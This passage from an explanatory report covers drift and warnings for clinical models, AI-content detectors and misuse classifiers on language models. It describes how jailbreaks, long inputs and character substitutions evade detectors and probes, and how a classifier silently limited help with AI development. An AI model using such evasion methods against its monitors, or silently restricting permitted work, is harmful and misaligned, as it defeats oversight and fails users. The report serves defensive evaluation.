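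*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) found a similar pattern in children's emergency visits. Without updates, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its daily bed error almost quadrupled, from 2.73 to 10.6. Weekly retraining kept the error at 1.78 in 2024, and monthly retraining was not significantly worse over the whole period. Retraining worked well partly because both studies ran their models on old records. The models' predictions had never influenced those patients' care, so the problem Vaid and colleagues describe could not arise.

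Some outcomes also take too long to be useful as a warning. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests monitoring an earlier outcome instead, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the delay, but treatment can distort the earlier outcome just as easily.

### Who should do the monitoring

Most published advice gives hospitals the main responsibility. In their study of pandemic alerts, Wong and colleagues say health systems must be able to assess AI alerts quickly and disable them. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, argues in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that hospitals need a plan for periods with too many alerts to handle, and that a committee for clinical AI is a first step. The 2026 study of the revised model recommends that each hospital test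 the model on its own patients, and notes that many install such tools without doing so.

Hospitals can see how alerts affect their staff and patients better than Epic can, but Epic is better able to find out why its proprietary model has changed. A hospital that sees only its own data also can't tell whether others have the same problem. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends that a hospital committee work with the developer on continuous monitoring.

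The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI)'s *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lays out this division of work in a form. For each performance measure of a sepsis model, the form has entries for how often to check it, whether the developer or the hospital should do so, and whether a significant change requires notifying the other party. A hospital and a developer could use these entries to agree on who must warn whom before a problem occurs.

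*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment, and describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. In 2019, Saint Louis University Hospital routinely checked how often alerts appeared and how quickly staff answered them, but it was still collecting the data to compare the model's accuracy with Epic's predictions. Checks like these could have revealed the surge of alerts in 2020, but not that the model had missed two in three sepsis cases at Michigan the year before.

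## Detectors of AI-generated text and images

The text and images that AI detectors are meant to find change whenever a company releases a new generator, the model that produces them, even if its users aren't trying to evade detection. Human writing and photography change more slowly, so the input shift is mostly in the AI-generated class. A detector's detection rate can therefore fall while its false-alarm rate stays the same, as in the million-file example.

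### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

OpenAI released a free detector of AI-written text in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. The company made it by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by a language model. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the detector flagged 26% of the AI-written texts in a difficult English test set and 9% of the human-written ones. If a teacher had used it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, then at those rates it would have flagged 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 of the other 900. Only about one in four flagged essays would have been AI-written.

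OpenAI published the detector with a list of its limits. The detector was very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters and worked much worse outside English. It could not tell whether a person or an AI had written text that anyone would write the same way, such as a list of prime numbers. Users could evade it by editing the text. On text unlike its training data, it was sometimes extremely confident and wrong. OpenAI advised against using it as the main basis for a decision.

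In July 2023, OpenAI withdrew the detector because of its low accuracy. Providers rarely retire a detector in public, and OpenAI announced this withdrawal only in a note added to the January post. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written* (2023) described the withdrawal as quiet. A teacher who had relied on the tool in spring would have learned of the problem only by returning to the page or reading the news.

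The withdrawal isn't clear evidence of drift, because the detection rate was already low at launch and the note included no new figures to show whether it had fallen further.

### The same detector on eleven generators

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how much detection depends on the generator and its settings. They took about 15,000 human-written documents of eight kinds, including news, recipes, poetry and film reviews, and had 11 language models write a counterpart to each. Variations and deliberate alterations brought the collection to more than six million texts. They ran 12 detectors on it, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the human-written texts. The table gives detection rates for four of the detectors on unaltered text.

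| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, chat version | All 11 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 96% | 54% | 34% | 48% | 61% | 57% |
| GPTZero | 39% | 99% | 97% | 29% | 96% | 67% |
| Binoculars | 69% | 100% | 92% | 62% | 92% | 80% |
| Originality | 99% | 98% | 90% | 71% | 96% | 85% |

OpenAI's researchers built the RoBERTa detector to find text by GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it missed two thirds of the text by GPT-4. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught nearly all the text by ChatGPT and GPT-4 but missed most of the text by GPT-2. So a detector can be unreliable on any generator unlike those it was built for, whether newer or older.

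Ordinary settings also affected detection rates. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the user can have it always take the most likely word or draw one at random. Some models also offer a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared. A user might add the penalty only to get less repetitive prose, but it lowered detection rates by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, Binoculars detected every text by GPT-4 when the model always took the most likely word, but only 0.1% of those by Mistral with random draws and the penalty.

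Deliberate alterations to the text affected detectors very differently. Replacing some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets cut Originality's detection rate from 85% to 9% but hardly changed GPTZero's. Replacing words with synonyms cut Binoculars' rate from 80% to 44% but raised Originality's to 97%. Someone who tries to evade detection without knowing which detector is in use could therefore make the text easier to catch.

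### Older benchmarks and media in circulation

RAID compares generators at a single point in time. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead compares how detectors scored on the datasets their developers had used with how they scored on media that circulated in 2024. The 2024 media came from X and from people who suspected AI manipulation and submitted items to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists. It included 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. A team of seven labelled the media by tracing sources and looking for signs of manipulation.

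The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The first two columns average three freely available detectors per medium.

| | Older datasets | 2024 media | Best free detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' scores fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores they list for the three video detectors give an average fall of 41%. Random guessing would score 0.5, so these percentages understate the loss. The image detectors lost more than nine tenths of their advantage over guessing.

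New generators explain only part of this. People tend to submit items they can't judge themselves, so the 2024 collection would probably have been harder than the older ones even without new generators. It also contained 52 languages, silent stretches and background music, which lowered the accuracy of even the retrained audio detectors by about 18%. The clearest sign of drift is in videos from diffusion models, a newer type of generator. Two of the video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on these videos than on others, and retraining on 60% of the collection reduced that gap to about 5%. The audio results in the last column may overstate accuracy, because the team consulted commercial detectors when labelling some of the recordings.

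*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of time by running unchanged detectors on three years of images from a single platform, X, where volunteers attach Community Notes to misleading posts. The test used 10,866 images that the notes and an automatic classifier had identified as AI-generated. For each year, it included an equal number of real images that posts had presented in a false context.

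| Detection rate | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE, a specialised detector | 75% | 39% |
| B-Free, a specialised detector | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3, a general model that accepts images | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, a general model that accepts images | 61% | 46% |

False-alarm rates stayed fairly stable, so a moderator who reviewed only the flagged images would have seen little sign of the decline, as with the failing malware detector. A manual check confirmed 91% of the "AI-generated" labels, so some labels are wrong. But label errors could explain the 35-point fall only if they had become far more common over the three years.

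### Results from 2026

The best current text detectors perform much better than those of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 authors before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the AI passages from either a short instruction or five samples of an author's writing style to imitate.

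| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, short instruction | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI passages missed, style imitation | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI passages missed, imitated scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

No false alarms in 495 passages is a strong result, but it is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 60 students. The miss rate varied by generator. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientific writing, though that figure comes from only 33 passages.

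In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported a larger test, on 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written English documents. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general language model given only a written instruction, also caught 97% and flagged one of the human-written documents. One member of the team works for Pangram's developer, but the Gemini result doesn't depend on that company's product.

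These datasets were public, so the detectors might have been trained on them. To check, the team added 200 stories that postdated the detectors' training data, including some by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The team also tried 1,000 recent news articles, and general models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of them. This agreement is weaker evidence, because nobody knew who had written the articles and two detectors can make the same mistake.

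The answer also depends on what counts as AI-written. The leading general models recognised AI involvement in only about 80% of cases where a model had rewritten or polished a person's text. Some of those edits changed just 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on such texts because it labels a text as AI-assisted only when the amount of editing passes a threshold.

The results for images are much worse, at least for published detectors used as released. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators, 14 dating from 2025 and 12 from 2026, including GPT-Image-1.5, Imagen 4 Ultra, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 4.5, and matched them with an equal number of real photographs. Fifteen such detectors were between 39% and 55% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. One of them, AIDE, flagged only 0.7% of the real photographs because it called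 almost everything real, including all but 0.1% of the generated images.

The team then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the images. On the rest, AIDE's detection rate rose to 88%, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. But retraining restored accuracy mainly for the generators in the training set. On DailyBench, another 2026 collection with partly different generators, the retrained AIDE was only 52% accurate, and the accuracy of the team's own detector, MAFDNet, fell from 88.5% to 69.8%.

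*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports more favourable results for a new detector, FOX. Its AUC was 0.961 across 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 newest, which include Midjourney v7, GPT-Image-2, Sora 2, Veo 3 and Seedream 5.0. Four rival detectors trained on the same data scored between 0.825 and 0.888 on those 14. FOX's developers ran the test themselves, and an AUC doesn't show how a detector performs at a fixed threshold. Still, the scores make it unlikely that images from current generators have become undetectable.

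Text detectors may look better than image detectors partly because their providers keep updating them. The 2026 text tests used current commercial products and general models, while Ding and colleagues tested research image detectors up to six years old and no commercial ones. The gap may therefore be smaller for people who pay for a maintained service.

### What theory rules out

In 2023, two groups disagreed about whether AI-written text would remain detectable at all. Let H be the distribution of human texts and M the distribution of machine texts. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set A of texts:

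TV = max over A of |M(A) − H(A)|.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate f by at most TV. The detection rate also can't exceed 1. The best possible curve of detection rate against f is therefore the smaller of f + TV and 1, and the area under that curve gives a ceiling for the AUC:

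AUC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) derived an upper bound on detector performance from the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68, and one with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 21% of machine texts. They argue that an evader can use an advanced model to imitate human writing more closely, which reduces TV and lowers the bound for every detector.

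The bound is a theorem, but it doesn't show that TV is small for real generators. On the texts tested, TV is at least as large as any detector's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. That difference was 0.17 for OpenAI's classifier, which was compatible with a low ceiling on detector performance. It was about 0.97 for Pangram 4.1 on the datasets of Desai and colleagues, which puts the ceiling above 0.999, too high to matter much. Further training also doesn't always bring a generator closer to human writing. In RAID, most detectors caught the chat versions of Mistral and MPT more easily than the plain versions. Sadasivan and colleagues note that watermarking is an exception, because the generator keeps TV high by putting a hidden statistical pattern into its text.

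Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several samples from the same source. Small differences add up. Suppose 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts have some trait, such as a certain turn of phrase, and the texts are otherwise alike. For a single text, TV is 0.2. With several independent texts, the detector can count how many have the trait:

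| Texts from the same source | TV | Ceiling for the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI-generated text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, provided the two distributions differ at all. A longer text can help detection in the same way because it contains more sentences. Those sentences are not independent, but a survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), notes that Chakraborty and colleagues' paper includes a version of the result for dependent samples.

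The extra samples are not always available. A platform that suspects an account of being a bot can examine hundreds of its posts, but a teacher may have only one essay. Even if the teacher has the student's earlier work, adding it would dilute the evidence if the student wrote that work without AI.

Both theorems concern the best possible detector for current human and machine texts. They don't address detectors trained on the output of old generators, which can fail even when TV is close to 1. For example, the released version of AIDE failed on the 2026 images because its training data were out of date. After retraining, its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 74 points, so the real and generated images were easy enough to separate.

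### What a warning could contain

Developers of these detectors can get labeled test data faster than hospitals and banks, which may wait months for labels. On the day a new generator is released, they can use it to produce text or images that they already know are AI-generated. Testing is also cheap. Epoch AI used 198 passages of about 500 words from each generator. At Pangram's standard price of $0.05 per 100 words, which Desai and colleagues quote, an outsider could check that many passages for about $50, plus the cost of generating them.

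A useful reliability signal could therefore start with a dated list of generators and the detection rate for each, all at one stated false-alarm rate. An average can hide a failure. GPTZero's average detection rate in RAID was 67%, but its rate for Mistral was 29%. The list should also give the detector's version and the settings and kinds of text tested. Epoch AI publishes nearly all of this for its June test and warns that providers can change their detectors without notice. Pangram had moved from version 3.3.2 to 4.1 by November, so Epoch's finding that it missed 10% of imitations may no longer hold.

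Other testers publish parts of such a list. Ding and colleagues give separate scores for all 26 generators. MAFDNet's average precision, which measures how well it ranks generated images above real ones, ranged from 83.5% for ERNIE-Image to 99.9% for GPT-Image-1.5. RAID has a public leaderboard that hides the labels for a tenth of its texts and lists detectors trained on the rest separately. Dugan and colleagues warn that any such collection becomes obsolete as generators improve, and that developers will tune their detectors to it. Among providers, OpenAI published error rates and a minimum text length in 2023, but its announcement didn't name the generators it had tested.

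An expiry date on such a list would warn users when its results may no longer hold. In the images from X, RINE's detection rate fell by about seven percentage points every six months. If the decline were steady, a provider that promised to stay within ten points of its published rate would have to let that figure expire after about eight months. But a single popular new generator could lower the rate by ten points in a week. A provider could handle both cases by setting an expiry date and marking each new generator as untested until results are available. Neither RAID nor Epoch AI sets a date after which users should stop relying on its results.

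A list of detection rates by generator helps less when the user doesn't know which generator, if any, produced the text, and software can't reliably identify the generator. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model in the study did so for more than 35% of texts from eight other developers. Opus 5.5 usually attributed texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. A provider could instead weight its detection rates by how widely people use each generator, and state what share of use its tests cover.

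Detectors could handle some of the remaining cases by abstaining. A detector can easily refuse texts below a minimum length, and OpenAI's could have refused those under 1,000 characters instead of relying on users to read the warning. Refusing unfamiliar texts is harder, and conformal methods like those used for Android malware would still not reject machine text that closely resembles ordinary human writing.

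False-alarm rates should also be reported with a date, but recent writing that is known to be human is harder to get. Epoch AI used writing from before 2022 because it could be nearly certain that no language model had contributed. If people now write differently, perhaps because they read so much AI-generated text, a test on old writing won't detect a rise in false accusations. Desai and colleagues found a possible sign of such a rise when Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had judged human, compared with 0.01% of the older documents. But the recent articles may have been AI-written, and testers can't tell without a record of how the journalists worked.

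## Misuse classifiers on language models

AI companies train their language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. Some users get past this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer anyway. Companies therefore run separate detectors, usually called misuse classifiers, on the requests and often on the answers too. These classifiers have to cope with ordinary drift, as people find new uses for language models, and with attackers who keep looking for prompts that get through.

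Harmful requests can be hard to tell from useful ones. Someone who asks a model to look for security flaws in a program may want to fix them or exploit them. Misuse is also rare, so even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, as in the million-file example.

### Prompted classifiers and activation probes

A prompted classifier is a language model instructed to decide whether a user's request is harmful. It can draw on broad knowledge to judge an unfamiliar request, but it is expensive. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), checking every request with a model as capable as the main one could double the cost of the service.

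An activation probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe is a small model that turns these activations into a score for harmfulness. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

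Probes can work on text unlike their training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes trained on artificial conversations had an average AUC above 0.91 on several sets of real ones, which was about as good as medium-sized language models. But developers must decide in advance what a probe should look for and collect examples of it, so the probe may not cover dangers they didn't anticipate.

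### Training on short prompts and testing on other kinds

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes for Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their 3,175 training examples included only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and no long inputs. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a validation set of other short prompts. They also used this set to choose the threshold above which the probe flags a request.

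They then measured errors on nine test sets, all of which differed from the training and validation data in some way. Four contained harmless inputs:

- short coding requests, whereas the harmless validation prompts had nothing to do with coding
- short questions about security, such as how a past breach happened
- conversations about security that never become malicious
- coding requests accompanied by large amounts of code, averaging over 900,000 tokens.

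The other five sets contained attacks. One had short attacks, another had attacks placed inside long stretches of code, and a third had conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. For the fourth, the team applied publicly known jailbreaks to short attacks. The fifth came from automated red teaming, in which one AI model looks for ways to get past another's defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, and an automated check confirmed that the answers were still harmful.

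### How a long input hides a short attack

Many probes score each token and then average the scores. If token j has activations xⱼ and the learned weights are w, the score for an input of n tokens is

f = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ.

Suppose one token scores 10 and all the others score 0. The average is 1 across 10 tokens but 0.001 across 10,000. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the short input and passes the long one, although both contain the same harmful token.

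An attention probe averages token scores using weights learned from examples, so suspicious tokens can count for more. In a long text, the other tokens can still outweigh them. If a harmful token scores 10, all others score 0, and the harmful token has 100 times the weight of each other token, the average is 1,000/109, or about 9.2, across 10 tokens. Across 10,000 tokens, it falls to 1,000/10,099, or about 0.1. A probe that takes the highest score instead of an average gives 10 in both cases.

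| Method | Score with 10 tokens | Score with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.001 |
| Weighted average | 9.2 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

When a classifier scores an input by its highest-scoring token, every additional harmless token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the probability of a false alarm is 0.01% for an input of 10 tokens, 9.5% for 10,000 and more than 99.9% for 900,000. A threshold that works on short prompts can therefore be far too low for long ones.

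Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests a probe that takes a weighted average of the scores in every stretch of ten consecutive tokens, using learned weights, and outputs the highest average. If the weights were equal, a single stray token scoring 10 among tokens scoring 0 would raise its stretch's average only to 1, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 10, would raise it to 10. A threshold of 5 would separate the two cases at any input length. With learned weights, a single token can count for more.

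### Error rates on each kind of input

The table compares four of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted classifier. The maximum probe was trained as an attention probe but took a maximum at test time.

| | Average | Attention | Maximum | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
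| Short security questions | 11% | 10% | 17% | 7% | 14% |
| Long coding inputs | 0.5% | 0% | 44% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security conversations | 8% | 3% | 70% | 11% | 20% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 14% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Long inputs | 99% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Several turns | 63% | 36% | 3% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 0.8% | 2% | 9% |
| Automated red teaming | 48% | 43% | 4% | 42% | 21% |

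The averaging probe missed nearly all the long attacks while flagging only 0.5% of long harmless inputs. The maximum probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs, and another version flagged 82%. The selected probe avoided both problems. Adding long inputs to the training data also reduced an attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to about 1%, but training required 22 times the resources.

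The selected probe solved the problem of length but still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those from automated red teaming. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. When they used an automated search to improve the red-teaming instructions, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%. Repeating the same kind of attempt worked at least as well as letting the attacking model learn from its failures.

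Some of these percentages are imprecise. The paper gives no error bars for the separate test sets, and some appear to be small. All the false-alarm rates for security conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 of them. If so, the selected probe's 11% is seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 22%. Sampling error of this size can't explain the difference between missing 3% of long attacks and missing 99%.

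The team also combined the nine error rates into an overall error score that penalizes false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. The selected probe scored 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the averaging probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error bars on these scores are wide, but resampling the 100 training runs strongly supports the claim that the selected probe beats older designs. The evidence doesn't support the paper's claim that one of the new probes outperforms all the language models, because Flash and Pro both have lower overall errors in its main results.

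### Referring uncertain requests to a larger model

A company can use a probe for the easy cases and a language model for the rest. This arrangement, called a cascade, has two thresholds on the probe's score s:

- If s is at or below the lower threshold, the cascade allows the request.
- If s is at or above the upper threshold, it flags the request.
- If s is between the two, a larger model decides.

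The middle range is a form of abstention, like the quarantine for Android apps with low p-values, except that a language model replaces the analyst and can decide while the user waits.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade had its lowest error when it referred about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. That error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, and referring more requests increased it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

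The savings are clearer than the gain in accuracy. The team reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. This doesn't quite fit the referral rate. If every request costs the same, referring 8% of them to Flash should cost about one twelfth as much as sending them all. The referred requests may have been shorter than average, or the two figures may come from different thresholds. An appendix also gives the referral rate as about 3%. On any of these figures, the cascade is far cheaper than running Flash on everything.

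### Whether more referrals would reveal drift

A service might receive a million requests a day, including 1,000 attacks, and refer 80,000 of the requests to a larger model. The referral rate is easy to track, and a rise means that more requests score in the uncertain range. But the rate depends only on the inputs and the probe, so it has the same limits as any monitor without labels.

| | Requests referred | Attacks flagged by the probe | Attacks referred | Attacks allowed by the probe |
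|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 80,000 | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| Attacks become ambiguous | 80,600 | 300 | 660 | 40 |
| Attacks look harmless to the probe | 80,000 | 300 | 60 | 640 |
| A new coding tool becomes popular | 110,000 | 900 | 60 | 40 |

A steady referral rate is poor evidence that the probe still works, because the most dangerous change, in the third row, doesn't affect the rate. The new coding tool causes the largest rise but hasn't made the probe miss any more attacks. A rise is still a good reason to examine the new requests.

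A cascade doesn't refer a request when its probe is confidently wrong about it. In the earlier example, the averaging probe gave a harmful 10,000-token input a score of 0.001, almost the same as a harmless one. A cascade built on that probe would have allowed the request unless its lower threshold were so low that it also referred ordinary long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6% of long attacks in the tests, but it can't catch an attack that is never referred to it. Attackers who imitate normal inputs are trying to get a score low enough to avoid referral.

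Other classifiers also make confident errors. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested PromptGuard 2, a small open classifier, on 19 sets of files containing attacks on AI agents. It classified all 19 as harmless, each with a confidence score of at least 0.991 out of 1, so a rule that referred verdicts below 0.99 for review would have referred none of them. The test cut each set off after 512 tokens, which may have removed part of some attacks.

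A company can look for the probe's confident errors by sending the larger model a random sample of the requests the probe allowed. In the third row of the table, the probe allows roughly 920,000 requests a day, 640 of them attacks. A 1% sample would contain about six attacks, compared with fewer than one on a normal day, and would add 9,200 requests to the 80,000 already referred. If the larger model wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless requests, as Flash did with short ones, reviewers would also have to sort through about 28 false alarms a day, but they could still notice the change within a few days. The check works only for attacks the larger model recognises, so it helps if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers.

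### Anthropic's cascade on real traffic

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Further testing revealed jailbreaks in which the harmful content was hard to recognise in either the request or the answer alone, so Anthropic introduced classifiers that examine the two together.

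The new system uses a probe with a single threshold. If the probe's score is below the threshold, the conversation continues without a second check. If it is above, a second classifier examines the exchange and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome, so the probe can't block a request by itself.

Anthropic ran this system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier and was the only check on the rest. The system flagged 0.05% of all requests. The company's summary describes this figure as refusals of harmless requests, but the paper defines it as a share of all requests. Neither gives the number of flagged requests that were harmful or the number of harmful requests that the system allowed.

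Evidence about what the system misses comes from people paid to attack it. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier pair of classifiers. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the new system is harder to defeat.

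Whether testing finds a jailbreak also depends on who does it. None of the paid testers found a jailbreak that worked on all the target questions for an intermediate version with two stages but no probe, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What developers disclose after release

Anthropic had to revise a classifier soon after releasing Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because several weaker models could find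 the same flaws.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it gives little indication of how the classifier would handle a new one. The warning also came from outside researchers, and Anthropic does not mention in its account any internal monitor that detected the problem first. The company has since invited other researchers to submit possible jailbreaks and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

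Anthropic later changed its biology classifier in the opposite direction. When Fable 5 launched, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. After retraining, the number sent fell by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful content, but it gives no miss rate for either version. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the number fell only because the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from harmful ones, or partly because it lets more harmful requests through.

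Companies have begun to tell users when a classifier affects their requests. One of Fable 5's safeguards originally limited the model's help with developing advanced language models and did not tell users it was doing so. After complaints, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made the wrong trade-off, and that users might see more false alarms while it adapted its classifiers to new threats. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever it sent such a request to a weaker model. OpenAI tells users when a request needs additional safety checks that may take longer.

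A user can learn from these messages what happened to one request, but not whether the classifier has become less reliable. The spokesperson's warning came closer to reporting this, but it included no rate or end date. An Anthropic support page lists the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026, including biology, but gives no figures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a decline in a related safeguard, stating that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

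## Satellite navigation and automated driving, where a warning is compulsory

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to tell users when a misuse classifier becomes less reliable, but regulators require warnings from aircraft navigation and automated driving systems. A navigation system must warn the pilot when the position it reports may be wrong by more than a set distance. An automated lane-keeping system must ask the driver to take over when it meets conditions it can't handle.

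### What aviation means by integrity

The accuracy of a navigation system is how close its positions usually are to the truth. Its integrity is how far a user can trust it, which includes its ability to warn the user in time when it should not be used. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, puts numbers on this for each phase of flight. In a Category I precision approach, the pilot descends on instruments to about 60 metres above the runway and must then be able to see it. For this approach, ICAO's *Annex 10* (2018) sets these limits:

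| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | between 10 m and 35 m, depending on the system's design |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Permitted probability of an unwarned error | 2 in 10 million per approach |

The alert limit is the largest error that may go without a warning. A system that reports a position 50 metres off to one side still meets the standard if it warns the pilot within six seconds. Time to alert starts when the error exceeds the limit, so any delay in detecting the error counts toward the six seconds.

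ICAO also limits the chance of an interruption to 8 in a million for every 15 seconds of an approach, or about one in 12,500 over an approach of two and a half minutes. This limit is needed because a receiver that warned constantly would never fail to warn of an error, but pilots couldn't use it to land.

These figures apply to the satellites, any supporting ground equipment and a fault-free receiver, according to the Philippine aviation authority's version of the standard (CAAP, 2023). They do not cover counterfeit signals.

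### How a receiver checks itself

The aviation community has known about receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) since the late 1980s, according to the *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report*. The receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal. Because its own clock is imprecise, it has four unknowns to solve for: three coordinates and the clock error. With four satellites, some position always fits the measurements exactly, even if one of them is badly wrong. Additional satellites make it possible to find the mistake:

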